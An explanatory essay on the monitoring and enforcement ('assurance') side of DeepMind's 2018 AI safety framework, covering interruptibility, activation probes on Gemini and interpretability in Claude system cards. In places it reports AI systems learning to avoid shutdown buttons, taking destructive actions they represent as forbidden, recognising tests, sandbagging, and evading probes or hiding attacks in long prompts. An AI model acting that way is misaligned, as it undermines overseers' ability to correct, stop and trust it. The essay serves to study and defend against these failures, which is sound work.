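# Assurance in DeepMind's 2018 AI safety framework: monitoring and enforcement

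## The 2018 framework and where assurance came from

Technical AI safety is the study of why an AI system's behaviour departs from what its designers intended, and of ways to prevent that or limit the damage. In September 2018 the safety team at DeepMind, a London AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, started a research blog. In its first post, Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and their colleagues proposed dividing the field's problems into specification, robustness and assurance. *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog* (Vika, 2018) announced the post on the forum LessWrong on 27 September. It quoted the team as saying that its views would change, but that the three areas covered enough ground to make "a useful categorisation for ongoing and future research".

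The definitions here are based on short descriptions written over the next two years by people who taught or applied the framework. *Safe Machine Learning*, a 2019 workshop at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference, used the three categories as its programme. Its outline described specification as defining the purpose of a system, robustness as designing it to withstand perturbations, and assurance as monitoring, understanding and controlling what it does.

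*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) illustrates the difference between specification, robustness and assurance problems with a robot vacuum cleaner. If the designers reward the vacuum for the dirt it collects, it may learn to puncture its own bag and collect the same dirt repeatedly. This is a specification problem, because the vacuum earns a high reward for behavior the designers did not want. If the reward is sound but the vacuum breaks a vase because its training included no vases and nothing marked them as fragile, that is a robustness problem. Assurance problems concern whether, in either case, anyone can work out what the vacuum is doing and why, and whether the owner can turn it off easily and safely.

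The line between specification and robustness blurs in places. Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish what designers want, the incentives they actually build in, and the incentives the agent in effect follows. They call a gap between the first two a specification problem. When circumstances change and the agent's acquired inclinations no longer make sense, they call it a robustness problem. Their example is human hunger, which helped our ancestors survive and now contributes to obesity. One could equally call this a specification failure, since the creature is pursuing the wrong thing. The distinction matters less for assurance, because people need to understand an agent and be able to stop it whatever caused the gap.

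### What assurance covered

Ortega, Maini and their colleagues divided assurance into monitoring and enforcement. Monitoring means inspecting a system to understand and predict what it does, and enforcement means restricting, overriding or stopping it. Interpretability, the attempt to understand a model from its internal workings, is an example of monitoring. Interruptibility is an example of enforcement. People can stop or override an interruptible system without the system learning to avoid or seek the interruption. For the vacuum, a log of its routes and a readout of its planning software would count as monitoring, and a barrier across the stairs and a stop button would count as enforcement.

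Interpretability needs something to read, and in most current systems the raw material is a neural network's activations. A neural network passes numbers through successive layers of simple units that researchers call neurons. Each connection between neurons has a strength, its weight, and a learning algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the network's mistakes, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). An activation is the number that one neuron produces for one particular input, or, in the definition used in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026), the strength of the neuron's response. For a basic network, Bleher (2026), in *The Tangled Web They Weave*, writes the activations of layer $l$ for an input $x$ as

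$$a^{(l)}(x) = \sigma^{(l)}\left(W^{(l)}a^{(l-1)}(x) + b^{(l)}\right).$$

Each layer multiplies the previous layer's activations by its weights $W$, adds a fixed offset $b$, and applies a simple non-linear function $\sigma$. A common choice of $\sigma$ turns every negative number into zero. For example, a neuron with incoming weights 2 and −1 and an offset of 0.5 produces 2.5 if the two neurons feeding it have activations 3 and 4. If they have activations 1 and 4, the sum is −1.5, so the neuron's activation is 0. After training, the weights are fixed but the activations change with every input, so the activations are the natural place to look for what a network is computing at a given moment.

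The ICLR organisers listed four research areas under assurance, each with a question attached:

- interpretability: how to determine, before large-scale deployment, whether a system works as intended, even without a formal statement of what it should do;
- monitoring: how to tell whether large-scale systems are performing well, and which tools help to diagnose and fix the faults;
- privacy: how to ensure that a trained system does not reveal sensitive information about the people in its training data;
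- interruptibility: how to ensure safe behaviour when shutdown is possible, given that an agent may learn to avoid interruptions that cost it reward.

"Monitoring" has a narrower meaning in this list than in the framework, where it includes interpretability. In the interpretability question, the organisers defined "working as intended" as being well specified and robust. On this reading, assurance includes checking whether the work in the other two categories succeeded. Privacy fits less well under assurance. Keeping training data private is desirable, but it doesn't involve inspecting or stopping the system, and Ecoffet and colleagues left privacy out when they defined assurance a year later.

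The workshop leaned heavily towards monitoring. Both talks in the assurance session concerned interpretability, according to the *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* by Krakovna (2019), one of the organisers. Cynthia Rudin argued that interpretable models need not be less accurate, and Beomsu Kim offered an explanation of why training a network against hostile inputs makes its gradients easier to interpret. Of the 35 accepted papers, 14 dealt with adversarial examples (inputs that someone has altered to fool a model), five with interpretability and one with privacy. Krakovna's tally has no entry for interruptibility. Of the papers summarised, the closest to enforcement is by Kenton and colleagues, who trained a classifier to recognise catastrophes and used it to block an agent's actions, but the report lists it under value alignment. One workshop is a small sample, but it suggests that enforcement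 drew few submissions in 2019 despite its place in the taxonomy.

The organisers placed assurance "before and during" a system's operation, a phrase that depends on the distinction between training and deployment. During training, an algorithm adjusts a network's weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers first pre-train today's general-purpose models on a very large body of text, images or audio. They then refine the models for particular uses in post-training, partly by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones. Deployment puts the finished system to its intended use, either inside the company that made it or among outside customers. Training and deployment overlap in practice, because developers collect feedback after release and keep updating the model.

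The workshop's wording covers more than work done after training, and the list shows why it had to. An agent can learn to avoid its stop button only while it is learning, so making an agent interruptible requires work during training. Tests on a half-trained model also come before operation. The abstract of *Safe Machine Learning*, a 2019 tutorial at ICML, another machine-learning conference, is slightly narrower. It describes assurance as methods for understanding opaque systems and for controlling them "during operation". The time limit applies only to control, so work on understanding a system can start earlier. Neither description makes public release the starting point, which matters now that companies use some models internally before, or instead of, releasing them.

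In safety engineering, assurance already meant justified confidence that a system meets its claims. NIST, the US standards agency, defines it as the grounds for such confidence. Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, ask developers of military AI for a structured argument, with evidence, that a system will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risk. The 2018 framework uses the word for a set of activities rather than for how well the evidence supports a system's claims. A factory robot with a working stop button but no test records has some assurance in the 2018 sense, even though nobody has yet made the case that it is safe.

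The two senses tend to be conflated. For example, *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) adopts the 2018 categories but defines assurance as the ability to verify that systems work as intended, omitting the ability to stop them.

### Control in the 2015–16 research priorities

Before DeepMind's post, research agendas already included work on stopping a faulty system. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) gave examples of the research advocated in an open letter with more than 8,000 signatures. The article first appeared in *AI Magazine* in 2015, and DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis was among those who gave feedback on it. Its programme for computer science had four parts. Verification concerns whether the designers built the system right, which means proving that it has certain formal properties. Validity concerns whether they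 built the right system, one without unwanted behaviour that the formal requirements permit. Security means keeping unauthorised parties from manipulating the system. Control means keeping meaningful human control once the system is operating, which the article summarises as "OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?"

The 2018 three do not simply rename these four. Russell and colleagues write a verification theorem in the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions $\phi$, then behaviour satisfies requirements $\psi$", and they describe two ways a system with such a proof can still go wrong. The assumptions $\phi$ may be false in the real world, or the behaviour may meet $\psi$ and still be highly undesirable, perhaps because $\psi$ was a mistake. Their example of a mistaken $\psi$ is again a robot vacuum. Asked to clean up as much dirt as possible, it repeatedly dumps out its container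 and cleans up the same dirt. The requirement should have been a clean floor.

In the 2018 framework's terms, a false $\phi$ is mostly a robustness problem and a mistaken $\psi$ a specification problem, so validity falls under both categories. The ICLR list places verification under robustness. Much of security also belongs under robustness, at least where the manipulation works by feeding a model hostile inputs.

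Control is the part closest to assurance, specifically to its enforcement half. In the short term, Russell and colleagues had in mind vehicles and weapons, and the technical work of passing control between an automated system and a person. Their long-term concern was that a system that picks whichever actions best complete its task has a reason to avoid anything that would keep it from continuing, including being shut down, having its decision-making changed, or being given a new purpose. They adopted the term "corrigible" for systems that lack this tendency, and suggested that researchers might design utility functions (formal rankings of outcomes) under which a system would not try to avoid shutdown.

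Russell and colleagues put some of what DeepMind's team would call enforcement in another part of their agenda, the section on security. There they discussed "containers", closed environments for systems that might behave badly in less controlled ones.

The article offers much weaker precedent for monitoring than for enforcement. None of its four headings is about understanding a system. The security section mentions anomaly detection, and the long-term section on control quotes a 2008–09 expert panel that recommended research on understanding and verifying the range of behaviours of complex systems. The word "assurance" occurs in the phrase "high-assurance systems", meaning systems with strong guarantees, which is close to the engineers' sense. The similarity between control and enforcement does not show that DeepMind's team borrowed one from the other. The article does show that "can I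 fix it?" was a recognised research question about three years before the blog post, separate from whether designers had built the system properly.

### Two categories in 2017

DeepMind's earlier classification grew out of reinforcement learning, a method in which a program learns how to act by trial and error. The program is called the agent, and whatever it interacts with is its environment. At each time step, the agent observes a state $s$, takes an action $a$, receives a number called the reward, $R(s,a)$, and moves to a new state. Its objective is to maximize its total reward over time. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, defines the agent's policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, as a mapping from states to actions. The policy may fix one action for each state or give each possible action a probability. For the vacuum, the state might be its position and sensor readings,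 the actions might be driving and turning, and the reward might be grams of dirt. The designers choose how to compute the reward, with no guarantee that it tracks what they want.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), whose authors also included Ortega and Victoria Krakovna, turned this last point into a test. Its environments are grids of at most ten by ten cells, each with two scoring functions. The agent receives the reward $R$. The performance function $R^*$, which is hidden from the agent, scores what the designers really care about, including safety. If $R$ and $R^*$ are identical, the problem is one of robustness, because the agent has the right target but something in its circumstances makes it hard to reach. If they differ, the problem is one of specification.

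The test split the eight problems evenly between robustness and specification. The robustness problems were self-modification, changes in conditions between training and testing, friendly or hostile intentions in the environment, and safe exploration. The specification problems were side effects, reward gaming, the absent supervisor (an agent that behaves well only when observed), and safe interruptibility.

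Interruptibility counts as a specification problem because $R$ and $R^*$ differ, as the off-switch environment shows. The agent loses one point for every time step and gains 50 for reaching a goal. Its route passes through a corridor where, half the time, an interruption freezes it in place until the episode ends. A button off the direct route disables the interruption. Pressing the button makes the journey longer but earns more reward on average, so an agent that maximises $R$ will press it. The designers want an agent that is indifferent to interruptions, and they approximate this by having $R^*$ match the reward only in episodes without an interruption.

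Leike and colleagues thought that an agent has an incentive to overcome robustness problems, because a more robust agent collects more reward, but has no incentive to correct a faulty reward function. They took this to suggest that specification problems should have higher priority. By the same reasoning, there is no reason to expect an agent to become interruptible just by getting better at its task.

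The scheme had no place for assurance and could not easily have added one, because it sorted problems by whether two functions coincide, which left no room for a third category. It also applied only to problems that a researcher can stage as an environment with a score. Leike and colleagues left out interpretability for that reason, saying that it was important but harder to express as a gridworld. Near the end of the paper, they acknowledged that a test suite can reveal a problem but cannot prove that none exists, and they called for interpretability and formal verification to complement testing. That passage already identifies half of the later assurance category as something the two-way division needed but lacked.

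The 2018 framework introduced interpretability and moved interruptibility from specification to assurance alongside it. The ICLR organisers wrote in 2019 that an agent may learn to avoid interruptions if they lead to less reward. By the 2017 test, this is still a specification problem, because the reward function favours disabling the switch and the designers do not want it to. DeepMind's team nevertheless grouped interruptibility with the ways people check and correct a system.

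## Monitoring from the inside: interpretability

The 2018 framework counts interpretability as monitoring because it yields information about a system and leaves open what anyone does with that information.

People want interpretability for different purposes. A user may want to know why a model reached a particular decision, and the explanation has to make sense to that user. A developer may want to check a finished model for hidden faults before releasing it. This check can take weeks and rely on tools that only specialists can understand, but its conclusions should hold in situations nobody tested. An operator may want to monitor the model's internals while it runs, to catch trouble as it happens. The monitor has to process every request efficiently, and it needn't explain anything as long as its alarms are usually right.

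Medical diagnosis was the standard example in 2018 of explaining a decision to a user. Suppose a network diagnoses pneumonia from a chest X-ray and highlights a cloudy patch in the lower left lung. A doctor can compare the patch with the patient's symptoms and overrule the diagnosis if the two don't match. Now suppose the hospital scanned its sickest patients in bed, with a portable machine that prints a small mark in the corner of each image. The network may have learned to predict pneumonia from the mark, even though it highlights the lung. The explanation would then be plausible, because the patch is real and a doctor would look there too, but false as an account of how the network reached its diagnosis.

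The doctor's inspection won't reveal this, because it tests whether the stated reasons are medically sound, not whether the network used them. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it matches the computation that produced the output. To test faithfulness, someone has to intervene, for example by erasing the mark and checking whether the diagnosis changes. A language model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before it answers, may also be unfaithful.

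One way to avoid the problem is to use models simple enough to read directly, which Cynthia Rudin defended at the 2019 ICLR workshop. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from very capable AI, leaves out such models because they often seem hard to scale up. Researchers who want to interpret the largest models therefore have to study the activations of networks that weren't designed to be readable.

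### How a linear probe works

A probe is a small classifier that reads a property from a model's internal activations, and the simplest kind is linear. Suppose an operator wants to recognise requests for help with a cyberattack. Building the probe takes four steps:

1. Collect example requests and label each one, with $y = 1$ for help with an attack and $y = 0$ for anything else.
2. Run each request through the language model and record the activations at one chosen layer. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a list of activations for each. Taking the list at one token, or averaging over all of them, gives one vector $h$ per request.
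3. Fit a list of weights $w$ and a bias $b$, so that the score $p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$ comes out high for attacks and low for the rest. Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$ is the sigmoid, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Fitting means minimising the average of $-[\,y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,]$, a penalty that grows steeply for confident mistakes. The language model's own weights stay as they are.
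4. Score new requests with the same formula, and act on any score above a chosen threshold.

Real activation vectors have far more entries, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. With $h = (2, -1, 0.5)$, $w = (0.8, 0.4, -0.2)$ and $b = -0.5$,

$$w \cdot h + b = 1.6 - 0.4 - 0.1 - 0.5 = 0.6,$$

and the sigmoid turns 0.6 into about 0.65. An operator with a threshold of 0.5 would flag this request, and one with a threshold of 0.7 would let it through.

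If a probe does well on requests it never saw in training, the activations carry information about the property in a form that a weighted sum can extract. An individual score is harder to interpret, because 0.65 means a 65% chance of an attack only if real traffic resembles the training data. If half the training examples were attacks but only one real request in ten thousand is, almost every request that scores 0.65 will be harmless.

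A high score also doesn't show that the model uses the property for anything. Shah and colleagues describe standard probing as "purely correlational" and rate the confidence it gives as low. In a causal test, researchers change the activations and observe what the model does next. In the worked example, subtracting about $0.71w$ from $h$ gives $(1.43, -1.29, 0.64)$, which brings the weighted sum to zero and the score to 0.5. The arithmetic guarantees that drop, so the test depends on whether the language model's answer also changes. An unchanged answer is still ambiguous, because other parts of the network sometimes compensate for a disabled part.

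The probe may not even detect the property its builders intended. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind were training probes to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. They noticed that one of the internal features best at separating the two groups seemed to respond to question marks. The harmful prompts were all instructions, while the harmless set included questions. They standardised the formatting before continuing. Otherwise, a probe could have scored very well by detecting punctuation, much as the imaginary X-ray network detects the portable scanner.

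For a runtime monitor, a correlation may be good enough, provided it survives contact with real traffic.

### Watching requests to Gemini

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested how well probes work under production conditions. They trained probes to detect requests for offensive cyber help in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's language models. A second language model could read every request instead, but one of similar ability could double the cost of the service. A probe adds little cost because it uses activations that the first model computes anyway.

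Their simplest baseline averages a linear score over all $n$ tokens of a prompt, where $x_j$ is the activation vector at token $j$:

$$f = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot x_j .$$

Averaging a probe's token scores fails on long prompts. If ten tokens in a million-token prompt score +8 and all the others score −1, the average is still about −1, so an attacker can hide a short request among repositories of harmless code. The averaging probe missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of long ones.

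The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further study scores a prompt by its most suspicious stretch. It slides a ten-token window along the text, takes a weighted average of the token scores in each window, and keeps the highest result. In the example, the window over the ten suspicious tokens would score +8. This probe missed only 3% of long attacks, even though all its training prompts were shorter. Training on long prompts also worked, but took 22 times as much compute. The team separately ran AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and builds on the best ones. After about 2,500 designs, it had also produced probes that take maxima.

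The table compares the averaging probe, the selected probe, and Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to act as the judge.

| Result on the test sets | Averaging probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms on short, ordinary prompts | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Short attacks missed | 13.69% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Long attacks missed | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Attacks spread over several turns, missed | 63.32% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
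| Attacks rewritten as stories, missed | 47.56% | 42.46% | 20.65% |
| Overall weighted error | 6.18% | 2.64% | 2.04% |

The overall figure weights a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are rare and Google wants to avoid blocking ordinary users. By this measure, the selected probe does slightly worse than Gemini 2.5 Flash, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Another variant of the probe has an error of 2.50% in Kramár and colleagues' results, worse than both Flash and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, although they write that it outperforms all the language models they tried.

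Combining the two methods worked better than using either alone. The probe decides the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to the language model. When the probe passed on about 8% of requests, the error was lower than with Flash alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. The error bars are wide, so the ranking of the methods is less certain than the saving.

The probe's overall error is low, but it missed 42% of the attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories, even though Gemini made only one attempt at each rewrite. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. The results support using a probe as a low-compute first filter, but they give little reason to rely on one against a determined attacker.

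Their findings informed probes that Google now runs on user-facing versions of Gemini. These probes are a slightly unusual case of monitoring in the 2018 sense, because they read the model's internals mainly to identify what the user is asking for. The study covered only inputs and did not test whether a probe could flag a problem partway through a response.

*Undercurrent* (2026), a system for running probes on language models in service, allows two arrangements. A probe in the path of text generation can stop a request before the next token, but it may slow the response. If a probe runs alongside generation and falls behind, by default it loses data rather than slowing the response, so the record may have gaps.

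Detecting misbehaviour by the model itself is harder. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) also studies misuse by users, and leaves open whether probes would work against models that deliberately try to evade them. The concern is greatest if developers use probe scores in training, because training can lower the scores either by removing the bad behaviour or by moving its traces to where the probe no longer detects them. Shah and colleagues warn that training against an interpretability method makes the method untrustworthy as evidence about the finished model.

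### Checking Claude models before release

Anthropic uses interpretability when it tests its Claude models before release, and reports on these tests in documents called system cards. In February 2026, it said it had experimented with activation oracles, attribution graphs and sparse autoencoder features in the alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. An alignment assessment looks for signs that a model behaves in ways its developers did not intend. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. An attribution graph traces how internal features contribute to one another and to the output.

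A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d f + b_d .$$

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so each entry of $f$ is either zero or positive. In a common version, training minimises $\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$. The first term penalises an inaccurate reconstruction of $h$, and the second penalises using many dictionary entries at once. Researchers hope that each entry, called a feature or latent, will match a recognisable concept, and they look at the texts that activate it to work out which. Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder doesn't need labelled concepts, so it can find ones its users did not think to look for.

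Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview has a separate section on *white-box* analyses, which use access to a model's internals. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of the methods, Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network. Its features included "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". To find the features that mattered causally, Anthropic then used gradients to estimate how much the output would change if a feature's activation changed slightly. This goes further than an ordinary probe, but the features' names are still interpretations.

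In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. Anthropic's interpretability analyses indicated that the model was "aware that these actions are transgressive" while taking them. This would be hard to establish with a behavioural test, because a deleted database looks the same whether or not the model registered that deleting it was forbidden. It matters because clearer rules will help less if the model already represents the action as forbidden. However, "aware" is a strong word for this evidence, since a feature associated with wrongdoing might be active simply because the situation involves a prohibition, without influencing the choice of action.

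Interpretability can also help check whether behavioural tests are reliable. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's finding that this model could often tell tests from real use "even when this awareness is not verbalized". A model that recognises a test may behave better during it than elsewhere. If researchers could suppress the internal signs of that recognition and rerun the test, they would learn whether the good behaviour depended on it.

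Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 puts its white-box analyses under the heading "Reliability of this alignment assessment", followed by a check for sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test. The card's summary bases its alignment findings on behavioural audits, external testing and the monitoring of internal use, and includes no interpretability result. Interpretability's supporting role here fits what Shah and colleagues thought in April 2025. They considered even low-confidence methods potentially useful as added evidence before deployment, but thought interpretability was very far from providing the confidence needed to support much of the case for a model's safety.

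### Understanding or control

Shah and colleagues sort interpretability methods partly by whether they help people understand a model or control its behaviour from the inside. Probing is a method for understanding. Their main example of control is the steering vector. Researchers make one by averaging the activations from texts that express a concept and subtracting the average from texts that don't. They then add the vector to the model's activations on a new prompt. Sparse autoencoders can serve either purpose, since researchers can read a feature or strengthen or weaken it.

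They apply the same distinction to six possible uses:

| Use of interpretability | Understanding or control | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a model for misalignment | Understanding | Any |
| Checking that stated reasoning is faithful | Understanding; control possible later | Any |
| Debugging failures | Understanding; control possible later | Low |
| Monitoring a model in use | Understanding | Any |
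| Red teaming (searching for inputs that cause failures) | Either | Low |
| Helping overseers judge a model's answers | Understanding | Complicated |

"Any" means a weak method is useful, but a stronger one would allow more. In monitoring, for example, a low-confidence probe is enough for a first filter that takes little compute, while a monitor that people rely on heavily needs a high-confidence method. Shah and colleagues expect interpretability to contribute most to understanding, because most other machine-learning techniques are already aimed at control.

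Their definition of control doesn't match the 2018 framework's line between monitoring and enforcement. If a probe detects harmful intent and the surrounding software then stops the model from generating text, they do not count this as control, because nothing has intervened inside the model. In the 2018 terms, the probe is monitoring and the stop is enforcement. Steering comes out of interpretability research, but using it to suppress a behaviour is closer to enforcement than to monitoring.

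### The dispute over practical value

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer a network's concepts and algorithms. Researchers disagree about how much it adds to simpler methods. Smith and colleagues set out to test this for sparse autoencoders, in which their team had invested heavily. They reasoned that if the technique was finding the concepts a model uses, it should help with some practical task that people already cared about.

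Smith and colleagues chose the task of detecting harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model. The task was difficult because the final test used sources of prompts and jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's safety training) that the probes had not seen in training. It also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking for synonyms of the key words in a dangerous prompt. There were 4,046 training examples and 3,850 in the final test. They expected a probe that relied on a few autoencoder features to generalise better than an ordinary linear probe, because it would have less room to pick up accidental patterns.

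The ordinary linear probe did better instead, reaching an AUROC (the chance that a random harmful prompt scores above a random harmless one) of 0.999 on the final test. No probe on a single autoencoder feature could fit even the training data. Probes on about 20 features fitted the training data and did well on similar prompts, but did distinctly worse on the new ones. Retraining the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap. The autoencoder had also lost some of the relevant information, because a linear probe trained on its reconstruction did worse than one trained on the original activations.

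Smith and colleagues responded by lowering the priority of fundamental research on sparse autoencoders, while keeping the technique as a tool. They said the probing result alone would not have justified this change, and pointed to several other negative findings. But they also noted that Anthropic researchers had found a slight advantage for autoencoder features in detecting biology-related misuse. The comparison also somewhat understated the autoencoders' value, because they had revealed the question-mark problem and so helped to clean the data for every probe.

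Even that advantage may not be unique to autoencoders. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that simple baselines could spot accidental patterns and poor-quality data about as well. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the same researchers wrote that promising results had repeatedly disappeared once they tried hard to find a strong alternative. They did not rule out that autoencoders help with other tasks.

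In the comments on the DeepMind post, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks argued that the experiment tested the wrong claim. Even an autoencoder that split activations perfectly into human concepts might not produce better classifiers, because there was no strong reason to expect a classifier that used fewer concepts to generalise better. Marks also objected to treating the linear probe as a win for interpretability, because people who use a probe only to sort inputs, and never examine the direction it has found, haven't understood anything about the model.

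That second objection has force, and it applies to the Gemini probes. They are among the clearest practical successes of reading a model's internals, and they meet the need for monitoring by detecting harmful requests. But they do little to explain how the model works, which monitoring was also supposed to do.

Marks sees most of interpretability's value in overseeing a model's reasoning when no available data can isolate the part that matters. For example, a model might be telling people either what it takes to be true or what they already believe. When the two coincide, both mechanisms produce the same answer, so labels on the answers can't teach a probe to separate them. Researchers might still tell them apart if they could see the mechanisms. Marks cited an experiment on a classifier that predicted people's professions from short biographies and relied partly on gender. The researchers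 reduced this reliance by finding and removing the features that looked related to gender, without needing data labelled for gender.

Marks acknowledged that the experiment is weaker support than it first appeared, because deleting gendered words also worked well. Another commenter doubted that the problem would arise often if developers put as much effort into creating suitable data as into interpretability. The June 2026 finding about Claude Mythos 5 is closer to the cases Marks had in mind, since it is hard to label actions by whether the model represented them as forbidden. How much interpretability added there depends on whether a simpler method, such as reading the model's chain of thought, would have revealed the same thing.

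## Monitoring from the outside: inspecting behaviour

Behavioural inspection means learning about a system from what it does, without reading its internals. Suppose a language model works as a coding assistant, and its developer worries that it deletes files it should leave alone. The developer could set the model a hundred test tasks and count the deletions. The developer can do this before release, but the tasks are artificial. The developer could also search last month's logs, which record real tasks but show a deletion only after it has happened. A third option is to read the model's chain of thought from just before each deletion, which may include a reason, though not necessarily the real one.

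### A network that predicts other agents

About seven months before DeepMind's safety team published its framework, other DeepMind researchers tried to automate this kind of inspection. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) trained one neural network, the observer, to watch other agents and predict what they would do. They pointed out that people understand one another by attributing desires and beliefs, without examining anyone's neurons. They hoped that such an observer would eventually help people understand artificial agents. Pedro Ortega, later an author of the 2018 framework, gave feedback on the work.

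The agents moved around 11-by-11 grids containing walls and coloured objects, and each agent had its own favourite object. The observer watched an unfamiliar agent in a few past episodes, then predicted its behaviour in a new grid. The observer could see the whole grid and every move, but not the agent's reward function or policy.

The observer had three parts. A character network turned each past episode $\tau_j$ into a vector and added the vectors up to describe the agent. A mental-state network combined this description with the current episode so far:

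$$e_{\text{char}} = \sum_j f_\theta(\tau_j), \qquad e_{\text{mental}} = g_\phi(\tau_{0:t-1},\, e_{\text{char}}).$$

A prediction network took both vectors and the current state $x_t$, and estimated the probability of each next action, $\hat\pi(a \mid x_t, e_{\text{char}}, e_{\text{mental}})$.

The simplest experiment shows how much such predictions depend on what the observer has seen before. Each agent chose among five actions at random, with its own fixed probabilities. A number $\alpha$ described the population: when $\alpha$ is small, most agents repeat one action almost all the time, and when it is large, they mix their actions. If an agent has taken action $a$ on $n_a$ of $N$ occasions, the best estimate that it will do so again is

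$$\frac{n_a + \alpha}{N + 5\alpha}.$$

After a single move to the left, this gives 1.01/1.05, or about 96%, when $\alpha = 0.01$, but 4/16, or 25%, when $\alpha = 3$. The trained observer came close to these ideal predictions. It did worse on agents from a population with a different $\alpha$, because it still applied what it had learned about the first population.

In a later experiment, the observer sorted a group of agents into two clusters that the researchers had not known about. These agents could see nearby cells but had no memory. One cluster explored by following walls on the right, and the other by following walls on the left.

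The best-known experiment adapted the Sally–Anne test from child psychology. In the original, a child watches Sally put an object somewhere and leave. Someone moves the object while Sally is away, and the child has to say where Sally will look for it. A child who understands that other people can hold false beliefs will name the first place.

In the grid version, an agent saw its favourite object but had to walk to another location before coming back for it. When it arrived, the objects sometimes swapped places. The agent could see only the five-by-five square around itself. If the swap happened within that square, the agent became much less likely to turn back. If it happened out of sight, the agent still headed for the object's old location. The observer always saw the swap, so to predict the agent correctly it had to distinguish what had happened from what the agent could have seen.

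The observer correctly predicted that agents would react to nearby swaps and largely ignore distant ones, although its boundary between the two was less sharp than that of the agents' actual field of view. It did so even when its training included no swaps. Rabinowitz and colleagues concluded that this ability can arise simply from observing competent agents that see only part of their world, and did not credit any special feature of their design.

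The test agents were new to the observer, but they were of the same kinds as the training agents. The observer's predictions would have the least support when a system behaves unlike anything the observer has seen before, which is when a safety team would most want a warning.

### Capabilities and tendencies

Evaluations of language models also aim to predict behaviour, but they use tests designed by people rather than a trained observer. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues from organisations including Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities divided tests for severe dangers into two kinds. Capability evaluations test what a model can do, while alignment evaluations test whether it is inclined to use its capabilities harmfully. In a capability test, evaluators might tell a model to break into a computer and record whether it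 succeeds. In an alignment test, they might give it an ordinary task that a break-in would make easier and record whether it attempts one.

DeepMind's early work was mostly on capabilities. Mary Phuong led a project that included a game called "Make-me-say", in which a model tries to get an unsuspecting person to say a particular word. *Gemini* (2023), the technical report on Google's first Gemini models, describes tests of hacking, persuasion and deception, self-proliferation and situational awareness. The models solved entry-level hacking challenges but struggled with those that needed longer planning. They were not close to succeeding at most of the self-proliferation tasks, which involved acquiring resources and improving themselves. In 2024, Phuong and colleagues published a set of dangerous-capability evaluations covering mostly the same areas.

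The results of capability tests determine how much a model's tendencies matter. Shevlane and colleagues proposed treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misused it or that its own goals were harmful. A model too weak to cause such harm passes without developers having to establish its tendencies. For a more capable model, developers need controls against misuse and good evidence about how it will behave.

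Both kinds of test can miss things. A capability test may fail to bring out an ability the model has. GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, had existed for many months before researchers showed that asking it to reason step by step greatly improved its answers. A model may also underperform deliberately. Tendency tests must also give the model a convincing opportunity to misbehave. Shevlane and colleagues noted that a model's statement that it does not object to being shut down is little evidence of what it would do if it could prevent the shutdown.

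### A tendency test in detail

Most tendency tests examine how a model responds to a risk it already knows about. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) tested whether models would look for the risk themselves. In each scenario, a model had to decide whether to deploy a system in healthcare, fraud detection, content moderation, cybersecurity or drug discovery. It could inspect safety evidence first or deploy immediately. If it inspected the evidence, it received a finding and chose whether to halt, proceed or partly fix the problem.

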